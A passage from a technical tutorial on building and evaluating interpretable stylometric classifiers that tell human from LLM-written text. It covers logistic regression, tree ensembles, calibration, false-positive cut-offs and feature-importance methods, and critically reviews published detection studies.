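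The last step is to remove near-duplicate features. If two features are identical, weights of 3 and −2 give every text the same score as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair makes the same property seem to be evidence both for and against machine authorship. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, cut 26 candidate features to 14. They removed features that had a correlation above 0.9 with another feature, and features with a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning that the other features together explain more than 90% of the feature's variation. They also dropped features that added almost nothing to accuracy. Some overlap remains, since the final set includes word count, sentence count and average sentence length.

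### Logistic regression, with one text scored

Logistic regression multiplies each standardised feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b (the intercept), and converts the sum z into a probability p that the text is machine text:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5. During training, an algorithm searches for the weights that make the known labels most probable. It usually also penalises large weights so that a few odd texts don't have too much influence.

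The table below scores an invented text with an invented classifier that has three features and an intercept of 0.2.

| Feature | This text | Training average | Standard deviation | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sentence lengths, in words | 5 | 8 | 3 | −1.0 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 52 | 60 | 16 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Noun share | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

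The contributions and the intercept add up to 2.3, which gives a probability of 0.91. Each contribution is a reason a teacher could give a student: the sentences vary less in length than usual, the words and sentences are somewhat harder, and there are more nouns.

Each contribution to the sum also multiplies the odds of machine authorship by its exponential. A contribution of 1.1 multiplies them by e^1.1, or 3.0. The Reading Ease score multiplies them by 1.5, the noun share by 1.8 and the intercept by 1.2. Together, the four factors give odds of about 10 to 1.

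If the text had an average spread of sentence lengths, the sum would be 1.2 and the probability 0.77. With everything else unchanged, the spread would have to rise from 5 words to about 11 to bring the probability down to 0.5.

These reasons explain the score, but they don't establish who wrote the text. A person who writes even, formal prose will get the same score for the same reasons. Lipton's warning about weights also applies, since "three times the odds" describes this classifier, not sentence length in general.

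Shan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their 14 features, using human texts from five genres and machine texts from eight open-weight models. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, accuracy averaged 91.7% over ten random splits. Accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 95.8% for classifiers fitted to a single genre. It varied more for classifiers fitted to a single model, from 99.1% for Qwen 7B to 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. Two newer proprietary models were also hard to detect, with accuracies of 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

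The highest figures may not be reliable. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 97.8% in the main experiment but 80.7% when Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 new texts at the same temperature. A thousand texts should be enough to fit 14 weights, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the 17-point drop. The original result may partly reflect something unusual about the first batch of texts.

### How well a straight boundary works

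With two features, the texts that a logistic regression scores at exactly 0.5 lie on a straight line, with human texts mostly on one side and machine texts on the other. With three features they lie on a plane, and the idea extends to any number of features. Two classes are linearly separable if a boundary of this kind can divide them without error.

Biber's dimensions are weighted sums of features, so if LLMs combine those features differently from people, a weighted sum should be able to tell their texts apart. To test how well this works, Nieth and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to Biber's 67 features in each of their five registers, and another to all the registers together. They used equal numbers of human and machine texts and kept 20% for testing.

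| Register | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| News | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| Research papers | 0.951 | 0.989 |
| Fiction | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| Online instructions | 0.920 | 0.981 |
| All registers together | 0.881 | 0.949 |

Within each register, the classes are close to linearly separable, so a more complicated classifier would do little better on texts like these than one whose decisions can be read. The conversation result is probably inflated, though. The human texts are transcripts of recorded speech and the machine texts are invented dialogue, so the classifier may have learned to recognize transcription habits.

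The combined classifier had an error rate of 11.9%, while the worst of the five single-register classifiers, the one for online instructions, had an error rate of 8.0%. The best boundary therefore differs between registers, and a feature that helps identify machine text in news stories may not help in short stories. If the register of the suspect texts is known, it is better to train on that register alone.

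### Two other linear classifiers

Linear discriminant analysis also produces a weighted sum, but it calculates the weights directly from the averages and spread of the two classes:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_machine − μ_human)

Here μ is the list of average feature values in each class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A feature gets a large weight if its class averages are far apart relative to its spread, after accounting for its overlap with other features. The result is as easy to read as a logistic regression. The method also handles more than two groups, as in the comparison of student, expert and LLM statistics reports.

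However, the formula is optimal only if the features are roughly normally distributed and both classes have the same spread. Rates of rare constructions are usually skewed, with many zeros. The spreads can also differ greatly, as they did for MATTR in Kendro and colleagues' essays. Logistic regression doesn't make these assumptions, so it is usually the safer choice.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes, so only the texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the weights. El Attar and colleagues chose this method because it handles 284 features well, trains quickly enough for hundreds of experiments and has weights that can be inspected. Its score is a signed distance from the boundary, not a probability, so a score of 1.4 means little to a reader without conversion. SVMs with curved boundaries have no single weight for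 each feature.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A weighted sum cannot represent every useful pattern. If machine texts all have a moderate share of nouns and human texts have very low or very high shares, no single weight separates them, but a decision tree can do so with two cut-offs. Trees can also capture interactions, where what one feature indicates depends on another. For example, a tree can count a lack of pronouns as evidence of machine writing only in texts with many past-tense verbs, which are more likely to be stories.

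A small decision tree is probably the easiest classifier to explain, because a reader can follow its tests from top to bottom. But small changes in the training texts can produce a different tree, and each decision uses only a few features.

Random forests and gradient boosting improve accuracy by combining many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the texts, considers a random subset of features at each split, and averages the results. Gradient boosting, which LightGBM uses, builds trees in sequence and adds up their outputs. Neither method needs standardised features.

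In both cases, the result is hard to read even if every feature is simple. In a forest of 500 trees with ten comparisons on each path, classifying one text takes 5,000 comparisons, and the same feature may count towards machine authorship in one tree and against it in another. Importance scores can summarise such a model, but they don't show the full calculation. One compromise is to boost trees that each make a single comparison. Their outputs add up to one curve per feature, which a builder can print and check. Such a model can represent the noun-share pattern above, but not interactions between features.

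Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, compared a single decision tree with LightGBM, a boosting method. They took the openings of about 2,400 Wikipedia articles and asked six models to describe the same subjects in ten sentences. Average lengths ranged from 144 to 249 tokens. LightGBM used either 195 features from the program StyloMetrix or up to 3,000 frequencies of words and grammatical patterns. The table shows accuracy at telling each model's texts from Wikipedia's.

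| Model | Decision tree | LightGBM, StyloMetrix | LightGBM, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Orca | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Falcon | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Boosting reduced the errors by more than half in every row of the table, but the table probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable classifier. The single trees appear to have used only four features, including the type-token ratio of lemmas and the share of comparative adjectives. They also had no depth limit, so they may have been too large to read and may have overfitted the training texts. A logistic regression on the 195 features would have been a more informative comparison.

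In the plots of individual features, the frequencies of grammatical patterns were tightly bunched for GPT-4's texts but had long tails for Wikipedia's. This is an example of the kind of difference that a weighted sum misses. Przystalski and colleagues suggest that it arises because Wikipedia has many authors.

Readable features also helped them find mistakes. In early tests, features involving punctuation reflected how they had cleaned the Wikipedia text, so they removed punctuation from the frequency features. They later noticed that stray double spaces identified Llama 2, and left 83 features containing a space marker out of the comparisons with human text.

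These results show that ten sentences can be enough when every text is an encyclopedia entry, but they don't extend to other kinds of text. On a benchmark where classifiers are trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tested on reviews and news, the frequency-based classifier had a macro F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for a basic logistic regression. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review that covers this work, also warns that stylometric detectors do worse on short texts, mixtures of human and machine writing, and texts altered to avoid detection.

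Combining several models doesn't always help. In *Team SINAI-INTA at PAN 2025*, Jimeno-Gonzalez, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2025) used a logistic regression to weigh the outputs of a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a linear SVM. The inputs were 19 linguistic features and a weight for every word in the vocabulary. The logistic regression's weights apply only to the three models' outputs, so a reader can't tell from them what any feature contributed, although the team describes the system as interpretable. On the validation texts, the system's AUROC was 0.996, the same as that of the organisers' plain linear SVM, which used only word weights. The system's AUROC fell to 0.811 in the competition's final test.

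### The 99% claims of 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several small studies reported nearly perfect detection with a few features. The best known is *Distinguishing academic science writing from humans or ChatGPT with over 99% accuracy*, by Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023). They took 64 Perspectives articles, in which scientists discuss recent research, from the journal *Science*, and had GPT-3.5 write two short pieces for each. They then trained XGBoost, another gradient boosting program, on 20 features of each paragraph. They tested it on one document at a time and trained it on all the others, so that no paragraph from the test document was in the training data.

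The classifier labeled 94% of the paragraphs and all but one of the 192 documents correctly. On 180 new documents, it was right for 92% of the paragraphs and every document. The figure of over 99% therefore applies to whole documents, which get the label that most of their paragraphs receive. If each paragraph has a 92% chance of being labeled correctly and the errors are independent, a majority vote of seven paragraphs is right 99.9% of the time. Only 60 of the new documents were written by humans, so the false positive rate could still be as high as about 5% despite the perfect result.

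The task was also easy. The scientists wrote longer paragraphs than ChatGPT, and the standard deviation of paragraph length alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 on the training documents. Desaire and colleagues didn't use that feature, but paragraph length probably affected most of the 20 they did use. Fifteen of them record only whether a paragraph contains something, such as a bracket, a number or the word "but", and a longer paragraph is more likely to contain it. Using rates per word instead would have separated style from length.

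Desaire and colleagues describe their work as a method, not a universal detector, and later results support this. According to ChemistryViews, a follow-up detector from November 2023 correctly classified 92% to 98% of chemistry articles, even when the prompts told ChatGPT to write like a chemist. But it misclassified most human-written newspaper articles. Desaire told Scientific American that her team had given up generality for accuracy, and that building a separate detector for each domain need not be hard.

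*Gotcha GPT* (Gralha and Pimentel, 2024) reported similar figures, with accuracy from 0.97 to 0.99 for a decision tree, a random forest and two other tree-based methods on about 800 scientific texts. When all the methods do this well, the texts are probably easy to separate, and the simplest classifier is the best choice. These figures are mainly of historical interest now, since Shan and colleagues' classifier scored below 80% on text from GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4-mini.

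### Setting the cut-off for a chosen false positive rate

A probability of 0.5 is the default cut-off, but there is no reason to think it gives an acceptable false positive rate (FPR). To set the FPR directly, a builder needs only human texts that played no part in training:

1. Decide what FPR is tolerable, for example 1%.
2. Score the held-out human texts and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
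3. Place the cut-off so that 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 texts, it goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.
4. Score held-out machine texts with the same cut-off to find out what share the detector still catches.

The human texts should resemble those the detector will classify. A university could use essays its students wrote before November 2022. It should set a separate cut-off for each register if the scores differ between registers.

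Setting a cut-off reliably for a low FPR takes many human texts. With 1,000 texts, a cut-off set for 1% will usually have a true FPR between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 texts, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to more than 5%. A cut-off tuned on the test texts will look better than it is, so it has to be set on other texts.

The classifier also has to produce a graded score, so that users can make its decisions more cautious by moving a cut-off. Desaire and colleagues used an XGBoost setting that returns only a label, which prevents this adjustment for their paragraph classifications. Changing the setting to return probabilities would fix this.

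### Checking that the probabilities are calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it gives 200 held-out texts probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95 of being machine-generated, with an average of 0.90. About 180 of them should be machine texts. If only 150 are, the classifier is overconfident in that range. A reliability diagram plots this comparison for each range of probabilities, and a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal.

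The Brier score summarizes the check in one number, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, where machine text counts as 1 and human text as 0. The text with a probability of 0.91 has a squared error of 0.008 if a machine wrote it and 0.83 if a person did, so confident mistakes raise the score most. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. The PAN competition subtracts the score from 1, so that higher is better. On that scale, Jimeno-Gonzalez and colleagues' system fell from 0.978 in validation to 0.841 in the final test, so its average squared error rose from 0.022 to 0.159. The Brier score also reflects how well a classifier separates the classes, so it should accompany the diagram, not replace it.

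Logistic regression is often well calibrated on texts like its training texts, because it fits probabilities directly. Random forests tend to give few probabilities near 0 or 1, because their trees rarely all agree. Boosted trees can become overconfident after many rounds. A common correction, Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression on held-out texts with the classifier's score as its only input. It also turns an SVM's distances from the decision boundary into probabilities. It doesn't affect AUROC as long as higher scores still mean higher probabilities, because the order of the texts stays the same. Isotonic regression fits a rising step curve instead, which is more flexible but needs more texts.

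Even a calibrated probability holds only for a particular mix of human and machine texts. Shan and colleagues, like many researchers, trained on equal numbers of each, so their classifier's probabilities hold only when half of all texts are machine-generated. The real share may be far smaller. *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, a 2024 follow-up from Desaire's group, estimated it at 1% to 3% for published papers. If the invented classifier above had been trained on a balanced set, we would have to multiply its odds of 10 to 1 by 2/98 for a collection in which 2% of the texts are machine-generated. The probability for the example text would then fall from 0.91 to 0.17.

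## Ranking the features that drive the separation

Ranking a classifier's features shows which ones are worth computing, and it can reveal that the classifier depends on something unrelated to authorship, such as paragraph count. But two methods can rank the same features differently without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

*Feature Importance* (2023), a review of ranking methods for regression, states that importance has no ground truth. It distinguishes a feature's importance in the process that produced the data from its importance in one fitted model, and both from causal importance, which concerns what would happen if the feature changed. For example, a classifier might rely heavily on commas only because its builder left out a better measure. Adding commas to an essay would then change the essay's score without changing who wrote it.

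### One feature at a time

The simplest method compares a feature's average in human and machine texts and ignores every other feature. The usual effect size is Cohen's d:

d = (average in machine texts − average in human texts) ÷ standard deviation within the classes

Suppose the spread of sentence lengths averages 9 words in human texts and 7 in machine texts, with a standard deviation of 3 in both. Then Cohen's d is −0.67. If the values are roughly normal, this feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.68.

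Effect sizes are easy to explain, show whether a feature is higher in machine or human text, and don't require a classifier. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) matches ranking methods to the questions they can answer. It describes some of the more elaborate methods as arguably too complex and computationally demanding for finding out whether a feature is related to the label at all.

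However, an effect size can't show whether a feature adds anything to the others. If machine text has longer words, every readability formula will rank highly for that reason. Features that help only in combination will rank low, and d doesn't measure differences in spread. Testing many features also produces false positives. With 284 features and the usual 5% significance level, about 14 would appear to differ by chance even if none really differed.

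### Weights and tree splits

A builder can rank the standardised features in a linear classifier by the size of their weights. Each weight gives the change in score when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Often the others cannot stay the same. For example, using longer words throughout an essay also lowers its Reading Ease.

Weights also depend on the penalty that keeps them small during training. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1.0 and the builder adds an exact copy of it. A penalty on squared weights will split the weight into 0.5 and 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². Both copies then rank lower, although the information is just as useful. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every split, so either copy may end up with the whole weight.

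Tree-based classifiers have no weights, so software often ranks their features by how much they reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed a group of texts is. Impurity is often calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of machine texts. A group of 100 texts, half of them machine-generated, has an impurity of 0.5. If a cut-off on noun share divides it into two groups of 50, with 40 machine texts in one and 10 in the other, each new group has an impurity of 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. A feature's importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it, weighted by the share of texts that reach each split.

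Impurity importance measures how much the trees used a feature during training, not how much the feature helps on new texts. It is also biased towards features with many different values. Noun share has hundreds of possible cut-offs, some of which will separate the training texts well by chance, while a yes/no feature has only one.

### Shuffling, eliminating and retraining

Permutation importance uses held-out texts instead. A program shuffles one feature's values, such as noun share, among the texts and records how far the classifier's performance falls. If accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.84, the feature's importance is 0.06. The program repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results.

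Shuffling a feature's values across texts is quick because the classifier doesn't have to be retrained, and it shows how much that particular classifier relies on the feature. But shuffling creates impossible texts, such as one with 900 words, two sentences and an average sentence length of 12. The training data contained nothing like this, so the classifier's output may mean little. Conditional permutation reduces the problem by taking replacement values from texts whose other features are similar.

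Recursive elimination is a way to find a small set of features that is good enough. It fits a classifier, removes the weakest feature, and repeats until performance suffers. Pudasaini and colleagues applied it to 38 features, removing one at a time and using XGBoost with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the texts into five parts and tests on each in turn. They ran the procedure separately on PAN and COLING and kept 30 features for each. Using the order of removal as a ranking exaggerates small differences between features. When two features are nearly identical, the procedure removes one early and may keep the other until the end.

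Ablation retrains the classifier without a feature or feature area and measures the change in performance. Statisticians call the single-feature version LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". Retraining lets the classifier rely more on the remaining features, which it cannot do when a feature's values are only shuffled. Ablation therefore shows what a feature adds that the others cannot supply, which a builder needs to know before deleting it.

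### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. It starts from the model's average score and adds the text's features one by one until it reaches the score for that text. The credit a feature gets depends on when it is added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

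For a linear classifier whose features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its standardised value. The contributions of +1.1, +0.4 and +0.6 in the invented logistic regression earlier are therefore SHAP values. SHAP is more useful for boosted trees and forests, whose predictions can't be broken down so simply.

To rank features, researchers usually average the absolute SHAP values over many texts. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) does this for a gradient boosting classifier that uses measures of structure, compression and repetition. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.93, with an F1 of 0.96 for machine texts but only 0.80 for human texts. The paper's corpus includes text from the same six models that wrote Reinhart and colleagues' continuations. If it also has six machine texts for every human text, an average over all the texts mostly describes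 how the classifier treats machine text. A builder worried about false accusations should average over the human texts separately.

A high average SHAP value means that a feature moves the scores a lot, whether in the right direction or the wrong one. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so a feature that misleads the classifier in a new genre can still rank first there. SAGE, a related method, divides up the classifier's performance instead of its scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) gives the formula for a feature j as

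ψ(j) = (1/d) × Σ_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] ÷ C(d − 1, |S|)

Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features that excludes j, and v(S) is the performance with only the features in S. C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The formula averages the gain from adding j over all sets of each size, and then over all sizes. With 284 features there are about 10⁸⁵ sets, so software has to sample them. It usually permutes the values of the missing features instead of retraining the model for each set.

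### Why correlated features mislead

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.50 with no features, 0.80 with feature A alone, 0.78 with feature B alone and 0.82 with both. In an ablation, removing A lowers accuracy by 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04, and removing B lowers it by 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02. Together the features raise accuracy by 0.32, but the ablation results alone could suggest that neither matters much.

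Either feature can supply the missing 0.26. Ablation credits it to neither, because the remaining feature can make up for the one removed. Shapley values split it equally. A adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.04 if it enters second, averaging 0.17. B adds 0.28 or 0.02, averaging 0.15. The two values add up to the full 0.32.

Shapley values have their own problem with duplicates. The right-hand side of this table shows what happens after adding an exact copy of A:

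| Method | A | B | A, with copy added | Copy of A | B, with copy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, minus 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ablation | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

The copy adds no information, but ablation now ranks B first and Shapley values produce a three-way tie. Only the single-feature comparison stays the same, and it can't detect redundancy.

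Such duplicates are easy to create by accident. El Attar and colleagues used the feature software ELFEN. Its documentation, *Feature Overview*, defines corrected TTR as the number of different words divided by √(2 × total words), and Guiraud's index as the same number divided by √(total words). These measures differ only by a constant factor, so they are identical after standardisation. The documentation also defines root TTR as the square root of ordinary TTR, which ranks texts in exactly the same order as TTR and does nothing to correct for length.

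*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* considers conditional permutation, LOCO and a conditional version of SAGE suitable for testing whether a feature still carries information once the others are known, with no clear favourite. Its worked example also shows that the choice of classifier matters. A version of SAGE that ignores correlations gave reasonable results for a random forest but mostly negative importance values for a linear model.

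### Ranking groups and repeating the ranking

The most practical solution is to rank groups of related features. If A and its copy form one group and B another, the Shapley values return to 0.17 and 0.15, no matter how many copies of A its group contains. Grouping also makes the ranking more useful, because "vocabulary matters most" is more informative than a list of eight overlapping diversity measures.

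Any method that measures performance can work with groups of features. Ablation drops the whole group, and permutation importance shuffles the group's values together, so that each text gets a complete set from one other text. Exact Shapley values also become possible, because eleven groups have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, a realistic number of linear classifiers to train on a sample of the texts. The builder should choose the groups before seeing any results and keep closely related measures together.

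A ranking also needs to be repeated, because small differences between features may come from the particular texts or from random choices in training. A builder can draw a new sample of source texts, keeping each human text with its machine versions, then refit the classifier and rank the feature groups again. Doing this 100 times gives a range of ranks for each group, which shows which differences are stable and which ranks aren't meaningful, such as when a group ranks second in one run and eighth in the next.

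*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* shows that the error in an importance estimate also depends on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones. For SAGE, these errors enter for every subset of features. The paper favours combining several models and explaining the combined model, rather than explaining each model separately and averaging the explanations.

Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, provide a good example of how unstable an ablation can be. They tried to replicate a detector that Przybyla and colleagues built for a 2023 competition, where the training texts were legal documents, tweets and wiki articles and the test texts were news and reviews. One version of the detector combines a fine-tuned language model with predictability features, which record how probable other language models find each token. A second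 version adds word frequency and grammatical correctness. The difference between the two is therefore the value of those added features:

| Source of the English results | Macro F1 without them | Macro F1 with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.740 | 0.810 | +0.070 |
| Public code, run again | 0.603 | 0.699 | +0.096 |
| New implementation | 0.810 | 0.796 | −0.014 |

The same features clearly helped in two cases and slightly hurt in the third. Skurla and colleagues found several differences that could contribute. For example, the paper describes a random split into training and validation texts, but the code splits them by topic. The code also omits the paper's rule for stopping training early.

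They then added 26 features in seven groups: lexical diversity, word statistics, sentence structure, readability, repetition, punctuation and functional markers. They ranked the groups by ablation, grouped permutation and signed SHAP values, which show the direction of each effect. Lexical diversity ranked highest, but when the classifier already had the predictability features, the gain from adding these features was no larger than the variation between three random seeds.

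### Eleven feature areas compared

El Attar and colleagues made the largest comparison of feature areas. They sorted 284 features into eleven areas and used texts from 30 LLMs and ten genres. They retrained their linear support vector machine repeatedly, leaving out one area at a time.

The table shows the change in macro F1, in percentage points, when an area is missing. The full classifier scores 0.832 on the familiar texts, which come from the same genres and models as the training texts. It scores 0.811 on the new texts, which are news articles, dialogues, film reviews and answers to medical questions, with machine versions by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol.

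| Area removed | Features | Familiar texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness | 3 | −14.3 | −23.6 |
| Information (entropy and compression) | 2 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Surface (mostly length) | 6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Psycholinguistic ratings, such as concreteness | 77 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| Dependency relations | 47 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Emotion | 36 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
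| Morphology, such as tense and number | 58 | −0.1 | +2.9 |
| Semantic, such as hedging | 16 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Readability | 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Named entities | 19 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Removing the three lexical richness features lowers macro F1 to 0.689 on familiar texts and 0.575 on new ones. Removing any of the other feature areas lowers it by no more than 1.5 points in either test, and removing several of them improves performance on new texts.

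The team also removed feature areas one after another. With only lexical richness left, the classifier scored 0.780 on familiar texts, about five points below its score with the full set, but 0.894 on new texts, about eight points above. The classifier had evidently learned patterns from the other 281 features that didn't apply to new texts.

Assuming that guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.50, these results are enough to calculate Shapley values for two groups, lexical richness and the other ten areas combined. On familiar texts, lexical richness has a value of 0.21 and the other areas have 0.12. On new texts, the values are 0.315 and −0.004. The separate ablations therefore understate how useful the other areas are on familiar texts, because these areas can replace one another, but they have no net value on new texts.

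The importance of lexical richness varies by genre. When the test genre was missing from training, dropping the area cost 27.8 points on BBC news but only 2.0 on Wikipedia paragraphs. It also varies by model family:

| Model family | Trained and tested on this family | This family left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.3 | −12.1 |
| GLM | +1.6 | −7.3 |
| LLaMA | −0.8 | −18.0 |
| EleutherAI | −2.4 | −2.9 |
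| OPT | −3.2 | −13.6 |
| BigScience | −5.7 | −5.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | −9.5 | −14.4 |

For OpenAI and GLM, a classifier trained on text from the same family did slightly better without the lexical richness features. When those families were absent from training, removing these features made the classifier worse, as it did for every other family. One interpretation is that a classifier has to rely on vocabulary unless it has examples from which it can learn a family's other traits.

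### Testing the lexical richness result

The evidence for lexical richness covers many genres and models, and a loss of 14 to 24 points is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the other features is much less certain, because the new texts include only about 200 human texts from each of four sources and El Attar and colleagues used a single random seed. A change of a point or two could be noise.

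The main doubt about the result is that one of the area's three features, the count of words that occur only once in the whole data split, is undefined for a single essay, as described earlier. The ablation removes this count together with TTR and lexical density, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the count.

The benchmark's construction may also make the count favour human texts. The LLMs continued only 9,581 selected texts, so at most about 6% of the 150,858 human texts in El Attar and colleagues' version of *MAGE* have machine counterparts. Each continuation keeps the opening of its selected text, so a rare surname in that opening recurs in every continuation. The test set has at least three machine texts per selected text on average, so such a surname will seldom be unique there, while a surname in one of the other human texts can easily be. The count could therefore separate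 the classes even if LLMs and people had identical vocabularies.

This is an inference from the design, and neither paper measures the effect. There is some evidence against a large effect. Words are more often unique in a small split, and the new texts form a very small split, so each should have an unusually high count of unique words. A classifier that relied mainly on this count should then have put most of the new texts in the same class, but the classifier using the three features scored 0.894.

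TTR has the familiar problem with length. In two news examples that El Attar and colleagues print, the human articles are about six times as long as the machine versions:

| Text | Words | TTR |
|---|---|---|
| Human article on Dundee United | 978 | 0.276 |
| Llama-13B version | 160 | 0.675 |
| Human article on Wigan | 1,191 | 0.292 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 version | 190 | 0.558 |

With the β of 0.75 used earlier for Heaps' law, the machine TTRs would fall to about 0.43 and 0.35 at the length of the human articles. Length could then explain about 60% of the gap in the first pair and 77% in the second. It's less clear that length explains the ablation results, because the classifier still had the word count when the lexical richness features were removed. But TTR falls nonlinearly as texts grow, so it may let a linear classifier use length in a way that the word count alone doesn't.

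Macro F1 also depends on the cut-off. On familiar texts, the full classifier had an AUROC of 0.969. If its scores were normally distributed, a well-placed cut-off would allow an accuracy of about 0.91, but its actual accuracy was 0.835. For the classifiers trained on one model family, AUROC averaged 0.985 but macro F1 averaged only 0.741. Some of the changes in the tables may therefore reflect how well the cut-off was placed rather than how well the classifier ordered the texts. This applies especially to the OpenAI and GLM exceptions, where macro F1 with all the features was only 0.555 and 0.627. Also reporting AUROC for each ablation would separate the two effects.

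The areas also differ greatly in size and in how much they overlap with one another. Grammar is split across three areas (parts of speech, dependency relations and morphology) with 123 features in total, so removing one leaves two others with much of the same information. Entropy and compression also partly measure vocabulary but belong to a separate area. The study has no cohesion features, so its ranking provides no evidence about cohesion.

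A better test would be easy to run because ELFEN already computes the length-corrected measures MATTR, MTLD and HD-D, the last of which estimates diversity in random samples of a fixed size. El Attar and colleagues left these measures out because they considered them theoretically equivalent to the three they chose. A builder could replace TTR with MATTR and the split-wide count with a fixed list of rare words, then rerun the ablation one feature at a time. If the loss stayed near 14 points, the case for vocabulary would be much stronger.

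### A different ranking in scientific writing

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* ranks grammatical relations and punctuation near the top. It uses two sets of English texts from research on language processing. One has 37,760 conference and journal papers, split into those from 2020 to 2022 and those from July 2023 to the end of 2024. The other has 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and a revised version of each by GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompts for these revisions were requests that scientists use, such as "Please polish the following text".

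The study started with about 1,000 features and reduced them in several steps:

1. It dropped features that never varied and kept one feature from each group with correlations of 0.7 or more, which left 145.
2. It fitted penalised logistic regressions to 200,000 paragraphs in repeated cross-validation. It kept features that every fold selected, that had a consistent and significant effect, and that changed the odds by at least 5%. This left 45.
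3. It ranked these by their effect on the odds and took the top features from each of six groups, for a final set of 24.

This procedure, called stability selection, deals with both problems above by removing near-duplicate features before the ranking and discarding features whose importance depends on the sample.

Grammatical relations, punctuation and proper nouns ranked high in both sets of texts. Lexical diversity was generally higher in human writing, but not on every measure. The strongest single predictor for the published papers was stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), while for the revised passages it was the average age at which people learn the words used.

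Stopwords also changed direction. They were more common in the later papers but less common in the passages GPT-3.5-turbo revised. The top-ranked feature for the published papers is therefore probably not a sign of LLM use, and may instead reflect a change in topics or in the kinds of papers people write. That set is labeled by publication date, so many of the later paragraphs may be entirely human-written.

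The classifier for published papers was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.65. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because if LLMs had altered a share s of the later paragraphs and nothing else had changed, even a perfect detector of altered text could only reach 0.5 + s/2. Under those assumptions, an AUROC of 0.65 would require changes to at least 30% of the later paragraphs. The features explained 29% of the variance for the revised passages and 5.6% for the published papers, although the two figures come from different kinds of model.

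This ranking contradicts El Attar and colleagues' result less directly than it seems to. GPT-3.5-turbo polished finished human prose, which keeps the subject and much of the vocabulary, whereas the models in the larger study wrote everything after the first 30 words. The selection rule also kept at least one feature from every group in the final set, so vocabulary features could not displace all the grammar features. The measures differ too, since one is an effect on the odds with 23 other features held constant and the other is the loss after removing a whole area.

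Rankings can differ between datasets even when both consist of human texts and complete machine texts. In Pudasaini and colleagues' SHAP rankings, part-of-speech diversity dominates on PAN, while paragraph count and compression ratio lead on COLING. Some of that difference may come from the software, because the part-of-speech values for the two corpora appear to be on different scales. Paragraph count depends on layout, so its high rank on COLING would be a reason to remove it from a detector.

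## Testing on unfamiliar genres, models and prompts

Since the most useful features change from one corpus to another, a detector that works well on the corpus it was trained on may fail on others. Its builder can find out only by testing it on texts that differ from the training texts in a known way. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift.

### What to hold out

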